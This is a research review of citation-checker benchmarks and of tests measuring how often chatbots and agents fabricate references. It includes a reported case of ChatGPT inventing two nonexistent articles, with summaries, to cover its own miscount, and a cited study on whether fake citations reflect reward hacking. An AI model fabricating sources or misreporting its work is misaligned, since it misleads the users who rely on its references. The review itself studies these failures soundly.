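CiteTracer caught 1,154 of the 1,156 planted errors and wrongly flagged 34 sound references when given BibTeX input. These counts give a precision of 97.1%, a recall of 99.8% and an F1 of 98.5. The table lists the F1 scores for each class, with BibTeX before the slash and PDF after it.

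| System | Real | Potential | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| CiteTracer | 97.0 / 95.1 | 95.8 / 95.5 | 98.5 / 96.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.1 / 89.9 | 43.8 / 25.9 | 89.2 / 86.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.5 / 85.5 | 35.6 / 24.0 | 84.6 / 82.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.9 / 73.0 | 14.9 / 14.7 | 61.8 / 68.7 |
| Hallucinator | 68.7 / 58.3 | no such class | 38.5 / 38.2 |
| GPTZero | PDF only: 63.1 | no such class | PDF only: 67.3 |

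CiteTracer leads in every column, but GPT-5.5 is closer to it than it looks from the F1 scores. With BibTeX input, GPT-5.5 accepted 958 of the 1,023 sound references, against 965 for CiteTracer, and caught 1,118 of the 1,156 errors. With PDFs, it accepted more sound references than CiteTracer (957 against 923) but missed 113 errors, while CiteTracer missed two.

GPT-5.5 lost most of its points on the uncertain class, where it recognised only 78 of 271 cases. Li and colleagues defined that class themselves, and CiteTracer's score on it depends heavily on its specialised judges. When a single general judge replaced them, CiteTracer's F1 for the class fell from 95.8 to 20.8, well below GPT-5.5's. On a further test of 1,000 biomedical references, built with the same classes and error types, GPT-5.5 scored 92.8 on the uncertain class and CiteTracer 94.2. It isn't clear why GPT-5.5 did so much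 better on this test, but the gap on the first test is only weak evidence that chatbots can't handle uncertain references.

Hallucinator, an open-source program that queries about a dozen databases, bases its verdict on the title and authors alone. This put it at a disadvantage, because 758 of the 1,156 planted errors are in other fields. But it flagged 283 bad references in all, so it also missed at least 115 of the 398 title and author errors, which it should have caught.

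The checker in *CiteAudit* had an even higher detection rate on its own test, where it caught all 2,500 planted errors and wrongly flagged 167 of the 3,586 sound references (4.7%). On a separate set of references from real manuscripts, it caught all 467 bad ones and wrongly flagged 100 of the 2,889 sound ones.

The checker's perfect detection score seems inconsistent with its published instructions. The judge receives the title, authors, venue and year, but no DOI, and decides based on the title and authors. A reference to a real paper with an invented DOI should therefore pass. Because the planted errors include invented DOIs, some step outside those instructions must have caught them.

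The chatbots in the same comparison behaved very differently on the two sets. GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged none of the sound references in the planted set but almost half of those in the real-world set. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly flagged 94% in the planted set and 26% in the real-world set. For these two models, the rate of false accusations on the planted set did not predict the rate on the real-world set, although *CiteAudit* describes the two sets of results as highly consistent. The paper also reports that chatbots did not reliably search even when told to, which may explain part of the difference.

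Khajavi and colleagues tuned CiteCheck on 190 of their references and tested it on the other 792, of which it labelled 88.9% correctly. Its F1 was 98.3 for completely invented references, 86.1 for exact references and 81.7 for minor errors, which are easy to confuse with acceptable variations. The best chatbot, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with web search and 27 worked examples, got 83.2% right. Web search helped it far more than the examples did. It got 70.1% right with neither and 81.6% with search alone. Newer versions of all the chatbots in these comparisons have since come out, so the gaps may have changed.

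### What planted errors can and cannot test

Each planted error in CiteTracer's benchmark changes one field, while the conference rejects that the program caught averaged 2.24 error codes each. A single wrong field is harder to notice, so the planted test is more demanding in that respect.

In another respect it is much easier, because each altered reference still describes a real paper. Its correct fields lead the checker to the true record, and the checker then only has to spot the difference. An invented paper has no record, so the checker has to decide what an empty or irrelevant search result means. CiteTracer's planted cases hardly test that decision.

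The sound references were also easier to verify than those in an ordinary bibliography. Li and colleagues confirmed that each exact reference in the test appeared in at least one public source. This makes the labels more reliable, but it excludes the genuine works that a checker is most likely to flag by mistake. CiteTracer's false-positive rate of 3.3% (34 of 1,023) would therefore probably be higher on a bibliography full of regional journals and old reports.

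CiteCheck's benchmark includes complete inventions, but they may be unusually easy to catch. GPT-4o-mini wrote them under instructions to put at least one made-up name in every title. One result was a paper by "Farnsworth & Qanzar" on gravitational waves and the "HelioTrace Method". Fabricated references that occur in practice often stay closer to real papers. Neralla and colleagues compared the 100 fabricated references from NeurIPS 2025 that Ansari classified with the nearest real papers, and found an average title similarity of 62 out of 100. Where they could compare authors, the average similarity was only 8.

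The labels can be wrong. In one example from Khajavi and colleagues, the original reference dates a paper by Bean and Melchiorri to 2009, but the preprint number, astro-ph/0110472, shows that the paper appeared online in October 2001. If references left unaltered contain similar mistakes, the benchmark penalises a checker for flagging them. An audit of the labels in *HALLMARK* found 52 real papers that the benchmark had marked as hallucinated.

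*HALLMARK* also advises readers to treat its scores for bibtex-updater as an upper bound, because the same team developed the program alongside the benchmark. The same caution applies to CiteTracer, CiteAudit and CiteCheck, since in each case one team wrote both the program and the test.

Testing checkers on references that people have already rejected avoids some of these problems. Li and colleagues collected 957 such references, 807 from submissions to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, and 150 from another conference. CiteTracer flagged 97.1% of them. But every reference in this set is a known fabrication, so a program that flagged everything would score 100%. The result measures how often CiteTracer misses fabrications, not how often it wrongly flags genuine references.

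Neralla and colleagues make the same point about their own test, which used only the 100 NeurIPS fabrications. The AtomGPT checker called 66 of them "likely hallucinated", 28 "partial" and 6 "verified". Its detection rate is therefore 94% or 66%, depending on whether "partial" counts as a detection. The six misses follow from the way it calculates its score:

score = 0.60 × title + 0.25 × authors + 0.15 × journal

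The program marks a reference as "verified" if it scores 80 or more. If it cannot read the authors or the journal, it uses the title score in their place. One fabricated reference had a perfect title match, an author score of 33.3 and no readable journal, so it scored 60 (title) + 8.3 (authors) + 15 (journal) = 83.3. Another had a perfect title match but no readable authors or journal, and scored 100.

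A newer benchmark, *CiteAnchor* (2026), tests whether a checker can identify the work the writer meant as well as detect the error. To succeed on a fake reference, a program must flag it and then either supply the right correction or correctly report that none is possible. This is closer to what an author needs, because an author given only a flag still has to search for the intended work.

### Most flags can be false

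Most references in ordinary papers are sound, so even a checker with a false-positive rate of 3% can flag more sound references than fabricated ones. If 1 in 200 of 10,000 references is fabricated, 50 are fabricated and 9,950 are sound. A checker that catches every fabrication and wrongly flags 3% of the sound references will flag 50 fabricated references and about 299 sound ones, so about 86% of the flagged references will be sound.

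The table repeats the calculation with other rates, again assuming that the checker catches every fabrication.

| Fabricated | False-positive rate | Fabricated references flagged | Sound references flagged | Sound share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 3% | 50 | 299 | 86% |
| 1 in 200 | 6.8%, CiteTracer's rate from PDFs | 50 | 677 | 93% |
| 1 in 200 | 0.5% | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 3 in 100 | 3% | 300 | 291 | 49% |

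The last row uses the fabrication rate that Hell and colleagues found in AI-generated reading lists. The same checker's flags are much more likely to be correct for these lists than for a human-written bibliography.

If a checker wrongly flags 3% of sound references, and these errors are independent, a paper with 50 sound references has a 78% chance of receiving at least one false flag (1 − 0.97⁵⁰). A conference that rejected papers for a single automatic flag would therefore reject most papers by honest authors.

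Some tools in current use do far worse than 3%. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) ran five open tools on three documents with 104 references in total. They had checked every reference by hand and found 71 sound and 33 problematic.

| Tool | Problematic references caught (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
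| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 47% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 51% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 31% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 47% |

At best, about half of the flagged references were problematic, in a test where nearly a third of all references were. HalRef flagged 73% of the problematic references and 75% of the sound ones, so its flags did not help tell them apart in this test. If only 1 in 200 references were fabricated and Hallucinator flagged references at the same rates as in the test, about 99% of those it flagged would be sound.

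The trial is small, and 26 of the 33 problematic references came from one document, so the tools could easily rank differently on another sample. The high number of false flags is less likely to depend on the sample, because all five tools produced at least 20. Badalova and Mayr attribute the tools' limitations to misread PDFs, sensitivity to BibTeX formatting, gaps in the databases, query limits and difficult set-up. HalluCiteChecker, for example, searches only local copies of DBLP, arXiv and an archive of computational-linguistics papers, which leave out most work in many other fields. Badalova and Mayr recommend using the tools for a first screening, followed by a manual check of anything they flag.

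Hallucinator's score also depended heavily on the test. It caught 88% of the problematic references in this trial but only 24% of the planted errors in Li and colleagues' BibTeX test, where most errors were in fields it doesn't check.

### One preprint, two author lists

References to *CiteAudit* are a hard case for these programs because the preprint's author list has changed. Some papers cite it as Yuan et al. and others as Shi et al., and both can be right. An earlier version listed Zhengqing Yuan first, while the version of May 2026 begins with Kaiwen Shi, adds Weixiang Sun and omits Yuan. If CiteTracer found only the current record, its rules would class an author list copied correctly from the earlier version as hallucinated, because the current record doesn't include Yuan.

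The version change doesn't explain every discrepancy. Neralla and colleagues cite the preprint with Yuan as first author, but they also list a "Kexin Shi" and a "Zhaonan Zhang", while both versions name Kaiwen Shi and Zheyuan Zhang. The checker their paper describes would miss these two errors because it compares only surnames. Five of the six cited surnames match the current record, which gives an author score of 83.3. With a perfect title match, the total is at least 80.8 even if the journal doesn't match, and the program would label the reference "verified".

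## Tests that ask a system to find literature

To measure how often AI systems make reference errors, researchers give a system a topic, ask it for literature and look up the references it returns. Planted errors can't be used for this because they only test how well a checker works. Fabrication rates in the literature-request tests range from zero to 95%. Part of the range reflects real differences between systems, since a chat model that writes from memory usually invents far more references than one that searches. The rest comes from differences in how hard the prompt pushes for references and how the testers decide whether a work exists.

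### Early tests

In Walters and Wilder's test of April 2023, 55% of the 222 works that GPT-3.5 cited and 18% of the 414 that GPT-4 cited did not exist. Among references to real works, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's had substantive errors. Overall, about 74% of GPT-3.5's references and 38% of GPT-4's were either fabricated or substantively wrong. GPT-4 fabricated 8% of the books it cited but 70% of the book chapters. Walters and Wilder accepted near-matches on title and authors, so a slightly garbled title did not count as a fabrication.

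*Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* (Ettien, Downing and colleagues, 2026) tested six chat tools on two medical topics. The article came out in October 2026, but librarians ran the tests about two years earlier, in August and September 2024. ChatGPT invented 70% of its references, Gemini 63%, Copilot 42% and Claude 27%. Perplexity invented 10 of 334 (3%), and OpenEvidence, a search tool for clinicians, invented none. These rates count repeated references every time they appeared. Invented references were rarely repeated, unlike real ones, so removing duplicates raised Copilot's rate from 42% to 73%.

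In a much larger test, *GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) asked each of 13 models released between December 2024 and September 2025 for lists of 10, 20 or 30 references in 40 areas of computer science. The models produced about 332,000 references. The fabrication rate was 14% for DeepSeek-Chat-V3.1, 22% for Claude Sonnet 4, 51% for GPT-5 and 95% for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B.

Xu and colleagues used a program that checked only titles. They treated a reference as fabricated unless the program found a title at least 90% similar. This check would miss invented authors attached to a real title, and it would count a real paper as fabricated if its title was badly garbled. Xu and colleagues also gave the models no way to decline. Their prompt required exactly the requested number of references and prohibited explanations, apologies and empty lists.

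Turning on web search and step-by-step reasoning did not help consistently. The average rate went from 53% to 55%, and GPT-5's went from 43% to 59%. This is weak evidence against search in general, because Xu and colleagues used the models through a third-party service, whose search setting may work differently from the search built into ChatGPT or Gemini. The models seemed to rely heavily on memory. Of the references dated 2000, 28% were fabricated, compared with 99% of those dated 2025, a year that many of the models could have seen little of in training.

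### Eight physics projects

In mid-2025, Hell and colleagues tested GPT-4o, ChatGPT Deep Research and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all of which could search online. Eight graduate students and postdocs each described one of their own projects in two short paragraphs, on subjects including fading galactic nuclei, black-hole mergers, laser-machined ceramics and a theory of cosmic inflation. Other students, who had not worked on these projects, put the paragraphs into a standard prompt and gave it to the three systems.

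The prompt set a limit of 50 refereed papers per project, listed in tables with the title, first author, journal, year, DOI and link. Unlike Xu and colleagues' prompt, it set no minimum number of references. It required the systems to write "NA" for any unavailable detail, whereas Xu and colleagues' prompt allowed gaps only for links and DOIs.

The experts also ran their own searches and chose 194 papers. The systems returned 701 references, only 46 of which matched an expert's choice. Hell and colleagues excluded the matching references from their error check and merged duplicates, which left 641. The matching papers certainly exist, so excluding them makes the fabrication rate slightly too high. Including them would lower it from 3.4% to about 3.2%.

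Hell and colleagues checked each reference by DOI first, then by link and finally by title search, and counted it as fabricated only if all three failed. When the DOI or link worked, they compared the reference's title, first author, year and journal with Crossref's record.

| System | References checked | Perfect | Real, with a wrong field | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Deep Research | 139 | 108 (78%) | 31 (22%) | 0 |
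| GPT-4o | 196 | 46 (23%) | 149 (76%) | 1 (0.5%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 306 | 57 (19%) | 228 (75%) | 21 (7%) |
| All three | 641 | 211 (33%) | 408 (64%) | 22 (3%) |
| ChatGPT Pro 5.5 (July 2026, one project) | 40 | 40 (100%) | 0 | 0 |

The research agent got far fewer fields wrong than the two chat models. The experts also judged fewer of its references irrelevant, at 13%, compared with 38% for GPT-4o and 48% for Gemini.

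Hell and colleagues could compare 399 of the 408 faulty references field by field. They report 306 wrong first authors, 181 wrong titles, 124 wrong journals and 105 wrong years, for a total of 716 errors. But they also report that 102 references had one wrong field, 206 had two, 37 had three and 54 had all four, which adds up to 841 errors. Both counts cover the same 399 references, so at least one must be wrong, and Hell and colleagues don't explain the difference. This doesn't affect the main results in the table above, but it would affect any attempt to re-score the data.

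### What a count of zero can rule out

A system that sometimes invents references can still produce a clean sample by luck. If each reference has the same chance *p* of being fabricated, independently of the others, then all *n* references will be real with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% gives a reasonable upper limit for the true rate:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

ChatGPT Deep Research fabricated none of its 139 references, which puts the upper limit on its fabrication rate at 2.1%. That rules out a rate like Gemini's 7% but not one like GPT-4o's 0.5%, so the test doesn't show that the agent is less likely than GPT-4o to invent papers.

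ChatGPT Pro 5.5 invented none of its 40 references, which puts the upper limit on its rate of invented papers at 7.2%. A system that invented papers as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash would have about a 6% chance of inventing none in 40. The result is much stronger evidence of a fall in errors within the bibliographic fields. If 78% of its references were perfect, as with Deep Research a year earlier, the chance that all 40 would be perfect is less than 1 in 20,000.

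Both limits are too optimistic if errors cluster, as they often do within a single list. All 40 references came from the project on cosmic inflation, and other subjects may be harder. ChatGPT Pro 5.5 returned 44 papers for that project, but Hell and colleagues did not score the four that the expert had also chosen.

### Checking by DOI first or by title first

Hell and colleagues' fabrication rate also depends on their decision to start with the DOI. Each of the 54 references with all four fields wrong may be an invented reference with another paper's DOI or a real paper cited with the wrong DOI, and the procedure puts both in the same class.

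Counting all 54 as fabricated would raise the fabrication rate from 3.4% to 11.9%. Even this may be too low, because a guessed DOI can easily lead to a different article in the right journal, leaving only three fields wrong. Also counting the 37 references with three wrong fields would raise the rate to 17.6%. The any-error rate would stay at 67% either way. Searching for the 91 titles would probably show, for most of them, whether the reference was fabricated.

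This also makes the result of zero for Deep Research less reliable. Hell and colleagues don't say which systems produced the 54 references, so some may be among the agent's 31 faulty ones. The result for ChatGPT Pro 5.5 isn't affected because all its fields matched.

For *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* (2025), Linardon, Jarman and colleagues had GPT-4o write six literature reviews on three mental disorders in June 2025. They searched Google Scholar for each reference, then searched several databases for its authors and title, and finally looked through the journal issue it named. They counted a reference as real only if they found a publication that closely matched both its title and its authors.

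By this rule, 35 of the 176 references (19.9%) were fabricated. GPT-4o gave DOIs for 33 of the 35, of which 21 led to unrelated real articles and 12 did not work. A check that began with the DOI would have found a real article for each of the 21 and classed them as real papers with wrong fields. That would have left 14 fabricated references (8.0%), assuming that no other link led to an article.

Of the 135 real references to which GPT-4o gave a DOI, 51 had a wrong one. Since real papers with wrong DOIs and invented papers with borrowed DOIs are both common, the 54 doubtful references in the physics test are probably a mixture of the two.

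The order of the steps doesn't explain the whole gap between the two studies. GPT-4o's fabrication rate was 0.5% in the physics test, far below even the re-scored 8.0%. GPT-4o could search online in the physics test, while Linardon and colleagues chose simple prompts without added retrieval. The subject also mattered, as GPT-4o fabricated 6% of the references on major depression, a heavily studied disorder, but 28% on binge eating disorder and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder. Linardon and colleagues conclude that nearly two-thirds of the references were fabricated or inaccurate, but their counts (35 fabricated and 64 with errors) give 56%.

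A third, stricter rule, from *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026), treats a wrong detail as an ordinary error if it still points to the same work, but as a fabrication if it points to a different one. Under this rule, a correct description with another paper's DOI could count as fabricated, and the 54 references would not need sorting.

Checking titles avoids the problem of borrowed DOIs, but it can count real papers as invented. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) asked six models to fill gaps in the citations of scientific texts, then searched for the titles in the Dimensions database. It found no match for about 30% of GPT-5.1's references. Claude Opus 4.8 then looked up 100 of the unmatched titles on the web. Of these, 28 were fabricated, 51 were real works with inaccurate titles, and 21 were works the database search had missed. If the sample is typical, about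 8% of GPT-5.1's references were fabricated.

The table shows how the three kinds of check treat four faulty references.

| Reference | DOI first (Hell and colleagues) | Title and authors (Linardon and colleagues) | Title only (Xu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented paper with another paper's DOI | Real, with wrong fields | Fabricated | Fabricated |
| Real paper with another paper's DOI | Real, with several fields wrongly marked as errors | Real, with a wrong DOI | Valid |
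| Real paper with a badly garbled title and the right DOI | Real, with a wrong title | Real or fabricated, depending on the checker | Fabricated |
| Real title with invented authors and the right DOI | Real, with a wrong author | Real or fabricated, depending on the checker | Valid |

### Short lists and long lists

*Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* (Di Febo, Jeanneret Medina and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, with web search available, and the academic search tools Elicit, Consensus and Scite. The study ran the free versions between August 2025 and January 2026 on four questions about a type of pacemaker treatment for heart failure. In the main test, which used at most ten references per query, no tool invented a reference. The sample included 154 references from ChatGPT-5.

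They counted a reference as hallucinated only if they could not trace it to any source by its DOI or title. If they found the intended article despite errors in the reference, they corrected the reference and did not count it, so the count of zero does not mean that all the references were accurate.

In a second test, Di Febo and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5 for longer lists limited to clinical studies. For each question, they requested as many articles as a published systematic review contained: 14, 11, 22 and 12. Ten of the 59 references (17%) were fabricated. Nine were among the last eleven references in the list of 22, and one was the last reference in the list of 12, so none appeared in the first eleven references of any list.

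Di Febo and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT-5 began inventing references when the number requested exceeded the evidence available. That can't be quite right, because each systematic review had found the requested number of suitable studies. It seems more likely that ChatGPT-5 ran out of studies it had found itself and filled the rest of the list with invented ones. But the evidence that longer lists lead to more inventions is weak, because each prompt ran only once and nearly all the inventions came from one list, on an emerging topic. Xu and colleagues found no consistent difference between requests for 10, 20 and 30 references.

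There is better evidence that asking for references at all encourages models to invent them. Naboulsi put 900 questions, some with no correct source to cite, to 12 versions of open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run). Some versions were base models, which have learned only to predict text, and others had been trained further to follow instructions and please users. Asking for citations sharply raised fabrication in the further-trained models but not in the base models, and the two effects differed by 48 percentage points. Asking for a longer answer had a much smaller effect. Naboulsi considers it possible that training rewards answers that merely look well sourced, but notes that the pattern would be the same if the models were simply following the request.

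ChatGPT-5 also did worse in a larger medical test. In February and March 2026, five medical students each asked it 70 questions based on orthopaedic guidelines (Bernstein, Bol and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*). It could search the web, but the students did not control or record whether it did. Of its 2,736 references, 7.1% were fabricated and 49.3% were correct in every field.

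Their definition is unusually broad because they also counted a study as hallucinated if PubMed did not list it, or if its PubMed number belonged to no published study. A real article in a journal outside PubMed would therefore count as fabricated, and so could a correctly described article with one wrong digit in its number. The physics test was open to the opposite error, since a working identifier could make an invented paper look real.

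The three studies give five different fabrication rates for GPT-5.

| Test of GPT-5 | Search | What counted as fabricated | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Di Febo and colleagues, up to ten references | Available in ChatGPT | No source found by DOI or title | 0 of 154 |
| Di Febo and colleagues, longer lists | Available in ChatGPT | No source found by DOI or title | 10 of 59 (17%) |
| Bernstein and colleagues | Available in ChatGPT | Not found, not in PubMed, or invalid PubMed number | 195 of 2,736 (7%) |
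| Xu and colleagues, search off | None | No title at least 90% similar | 43% |
| Xu and colleagues, search on | Through a third-party service | No title at least 90% similar | 59% |

No single number in this table describes how often GPT-5 invents references. The first row is the most relevant to someone who asks ChatGPT for a few papers on an established medical topic. The last two rows show results when the model was instructed to fill a list, often in areas of computer science where its knowledge was poor.

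### References that systems leave vague or refuse to give

A system can also have a low fabrication rate because it gives few references that can be checked. *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* (Kang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of five free chat tools in April 2025. Kang and colleagues asked the tools ten questions that parents ask about surgery for hypospadias, a malformation of the penis, and requested sources in each prompt. They were testing medical advice rather than literature search, but they checked every source the tools gave. The last column of the table leaves out mentions of guidelines that were too vague to look up.

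| System | Sources given | Fully or partly verifiable | Fabricated | Vague guideline mentions | Fabricated share of specific references |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 47 | 47 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 40 | 5 | 0 | 34 | 0% |
| DeepSeek | 39 | 6 | 13 | 20 | 68% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 33 | 7 | 5 | 21 | 42% |
| Zhipu Qingyan | 17 | 1 | 4 | 10 | 80% |

Three more entries, one from Gemini and two from Zhipu Qingyan, contained no reference. Gemini and OpenEvidence both score zero for fabrication, but a reader could fully or partly verify only five of Gemini's 40 sources. DeepSeek's fabrication rate is 33% of all its citations and 68% of those specific enough to check. The numbers are small, and Kang and colleagues counted any article they could not retrieve as fabricated.

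OpenEvidence's references were perfect, but specialists who reviewed the answers for clinical safety still raised five flags of the most severe kind against it, out of nine in total.

Refusals affect the rate in a similar way. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 55% of 24,518 responses gave a title that the search could not find. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, at 10%, but it declined to give a reference in 52% of its responses. When it did give references, 21% were fabricated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely declined and fabricated 13%. Opus 4.8 gave fewer false references per request, but a reference from Sonnet 4.5 was more likely to exist.

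In the same test, the fabrication rate was a poor guide to accuracy in the other fields. About 77% of Sonnet 4.5's references and 78% of Claude Opus 4.6's were verifiable, but 55% of Opus 4.6's responses were correct in every field, compared with 20% of Sonnet 4.5's.

An error count may depend on which parts of an agent's output are included. For *Comparing Manual and ChatGPT Deep Research on Systematic Search and Selection*, Bencze, Sokolowski and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT's deep research tool in May 2025 to review work on AI and dental implants. The tool reported finding 13 eligible articles but listed only 11. All 11 were real, and their DOIs led to them.

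Bencze and colleagues then asked ChatGPT about the two missing articles. It supplied two titles that do not exist, each with a summary and a reason for excluding the article from the review. The study's abstract describes them as cited articles, but they were not in the original list. The fabrication rate is 0 of 11 for the list and 2 of 13 (15%) with the follow-up answer included. The follow-up question assumed that two more articles existed, and ChatGPT did not correct its earlier miscount.

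The more common failure was leaving articles out. Two reviewers who searched PubMed by hand found 23 eligible articles, 12 of which the agent had missed. The agent took 19 minutes, while the reviewers took 13 and 15 hours.

### Academic search tools and newer agents

In the cardiology test, Elicit supplied 140 references, Consensus 158 and Scite 113. None were fabricated, as one would expect from tools that fetch records from an index. But the experts judged only 20% of Scite's articles relevant, compared with 90% of ChatGPT-5's. None of the comparisons described here included Undermind.

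Newer chat models sometimes fabricate more references than older ones. In *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, a test on neurocritical care, GPT-5.3 fabricated 27% of its references and Grok-4 fabricated 50%, while the older DeepSeek-V3 fabricated about 8%, based on the paper's relative risks. A DeepSeek model also had the lowest rate in Xu and colleagues' test, but DeepSeek produced the most fabricated references in the hypospadias study, so rankings from one test may not hold in another. More computation can help even without search. In *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026), GPT-5.5 had to suggest 20 references related to each of 1,000 papers without a search tool. More of its references were verifiable at high reasoning effort than at low effort.

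Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) ran the most recent test of agents, reported in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* In July and August 2026 they asked five systems for every peer-reviewed article containing the phrase "Spanish plume", the name of a weather pattern that brings severe storms to western Europe. A published review had already identified 102 such articles. Three of the systems were deep-research agents: ChatGPT Deep Research with GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini Deep Research with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Claude's Research mode with Claude Opus 5. The other two, Codex and Claude Code, are coding agents, which run on the user's computer and can operate a browser.

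Codex found 42 real articles, ChatGPT Deep Research 40, Gemini 16, Claude Code 15 and Claude's Research mode 7. The counts total 120 and include every article the systems named, so none of the five invented one. Gemini reported 35 articles but named only 16, so nobody could check the other 19.

Al Kalbani and colleagues matched the results to the 102 articles by DOI and title. Borrowed DOIs are less of a problem in this design, because an invented article with a random DOI would rarely match an article on such a short list. However, the matching does not show whether the authors, years and page numbers were right. The prompt also required evidence that each article contained the phrase, which made invention harder than it would be with a request for relevant papers on a broad topic.

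The five systems together produced 120 references with no fabrications, so the formula above gives an upper limit of 2.5% on their combined fabrication rate. The limit is 6.9% for Codex alone and 35% for Claude's Research mode, which produced only seven references.

The agents' main weakness in this test was again that they missed articles. Together they found 57 of the 102, and much of the problem was a lack of access. When Al Kalbani and colleagues repeated the search after signing in to a university library, Codex found 82 articles, up from 42, and Claude Code found 79, up from 15.

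## Tests that name a paper and ask for its record

An agent that searches for literature has to choose works and then write references for them. Some researchers test only the second step by naming a real paper and asking for its full reference. In April 2026, Rao and Callison-Burch published the most detailed test of this kind.

### The request and the answer key

The prompts named each paper as a colleague might, by its title and first author (or both authors if there were two), without the year, journal or DOI. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, all with web search on, each answered once per paper for 931 papers, producing 2,793 references.

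This design can't show how often a system would invent a work, because every paper in it exists and the prompt supplies the title. It also can't show how well a full deep-research agent performs, because the three systems handled one reference at a time, while an agent may have to keep track of dozens of records as it reads and writes.

The papers came from 40 journals and conferences in AI, medicine, materials science and quantum computing. Rao and Callison-Burch chose them in three tiers of familiarity:

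- Popular papers were the most cited ones from 2010 to 2022, with a median of 500 to 3,567 citations depending on the field.
- Little-cited papers came from 2015 to 2025 and were in the bottom quarter for their journal or conference. Most had fewer than ten citations.
- Recent papers came from 2025 and 2026, mostly after the dates at which the models' knowledge ends.

To build the answer key, the researchers looked for every citable version of each paper and fetched the records through a server run by Zotero, a free reference manager. They checked these records against DBLP for AI and quantum computing and against PubMed for medicine, but had no second database for materials science. When sources gave different years, they used the year given by the majority.

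Citing the preprint was acceptable, but a field left out of the reference counted as missing if any version of the paper had it. An accurate reference to a preprint could therefore lose marks for omitting the volume number of the later journal article. This mainly affects quantum computing, where 112 of the 250 papers first sampled had both a preprint and a journal version.

Fixed rules settled 93.6% of the 23,103 applicable fields. The rules ignored capitalisation and recognised 141 variants of journal and conference names. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small Google model, classified the remaining 1,472 as partly correct, substituted or fabricated.

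A person then relabelled 521 of the judge's decisions, including some from a later repair experiment, and agreed with 80.4% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects this figure for the agreement that chance alone would produce, which was 40.5% given how often each of them used the three labels:

kappa = (0.804 − 0.405) ÷ (1 − 0.405) = 0.67

That is slightly below 0.70, a common benchmark for substantial agreement. This makes the count of fabricated fields less reliable, but it doesn't cast doubt on the share of correct fields, because neither the judge nor the person could label a field correct. The judge labelled a wrong document type, such as "misc" for a journal article, as fabricated, while the person nearly always called it partly correct. Wrong document types are hardly inventions, yet they make up about a quarter of all the fields labelled fabricated.

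### Most errors were omissions

Of all applicable fields, 83.6% were correct, 10.1% missing, 3.5% partly correct, 1.8% fabricated and 1.0% taken from another work. The table gives the percentage correct for each field.

| Field | All papers | Popular | Little-cited | Recent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document type | 91.1 | 99.4 | 92.0 | 72.4 |
| First author | 91.1 | 97.3 | 90.4 | 79.8 |
| Year | 88.3 | 98.7 | 88.3 | 67.0 |
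| Journal or conference | 87.6 | 97.4 | 88.0 | 67.0 |
| Volume | 83.3 | 89.8 | 82.5 | 57.2 |
| Title | 80.6 | 90.6 | 74.4 | 71.6 |
| Pages | 77.5 | 93.2 | 74.9 | 41.4 |
| DOI | 75.5 | 90.0 | 73.0 | 52.2 |
| Issue number | 72.0 | 74.1 | 71.5 | 59.3 |

Missing fields account for about 62% of the errors. Of the fields the systems filled in, 93% were correct. The issue number has the lowest score in the table, mostly because the systems omitted it 24.9% of the time. When they gave one, it was right about 96% of the time. They omitted 16.0% of DOIs, and about one in ten of those they supplied did not match the record, although some of the mismatched DOIs led to a preprint of the right paper.

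A wrong DOI can lead to another paper, while the reader only has to search for a missing one. A study that combines the two in one error rate makes a system that leaves doubtful fields blank look as bad as one that fills them in wrongly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest overall score partly because it left out 13.8% of fields, more than the other two systems. About 93% of the fields it filled in were correct, the same as the average. Counting omissions as errors is still reasonable when the goal is a finished bibliography, since someone has to fill the gaps.

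The prompt contained the title, but the systems did not always repeat it exactly. Most mismatches were small differences in wording or formatting, which the judge labelled partly correct. A reader could still find the paper from nearly all of these titles, so the share of references that were fully correct (50.9%) understates the share that were usable.

### Famous papers and new papers

A paper's age and how well known it was mattered more than its subject or the system used. In this table, the first number is the percentage of reference fields that were correct, and the second is the percentage of references with every field correct.

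| System | All papers | Popular | Little-cited | Recent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.4 / 46.1 | 91.7 / 60.3 | 81.4 / 42.7 | 56.9 / 23.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.4 / 53.0 | 93.4 / 68.2 | 77.8 / 49.0 | 54.7 / 28.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.9 / 53.6 | 93.1 / 64.1 | 86.8 / 49.6 | 83.4 / 39.3 |
| All three | 83.6 / 50.9 | 92.7 / 64.2 | 82.0 / 47.1 | 65.0 / 30.4 |

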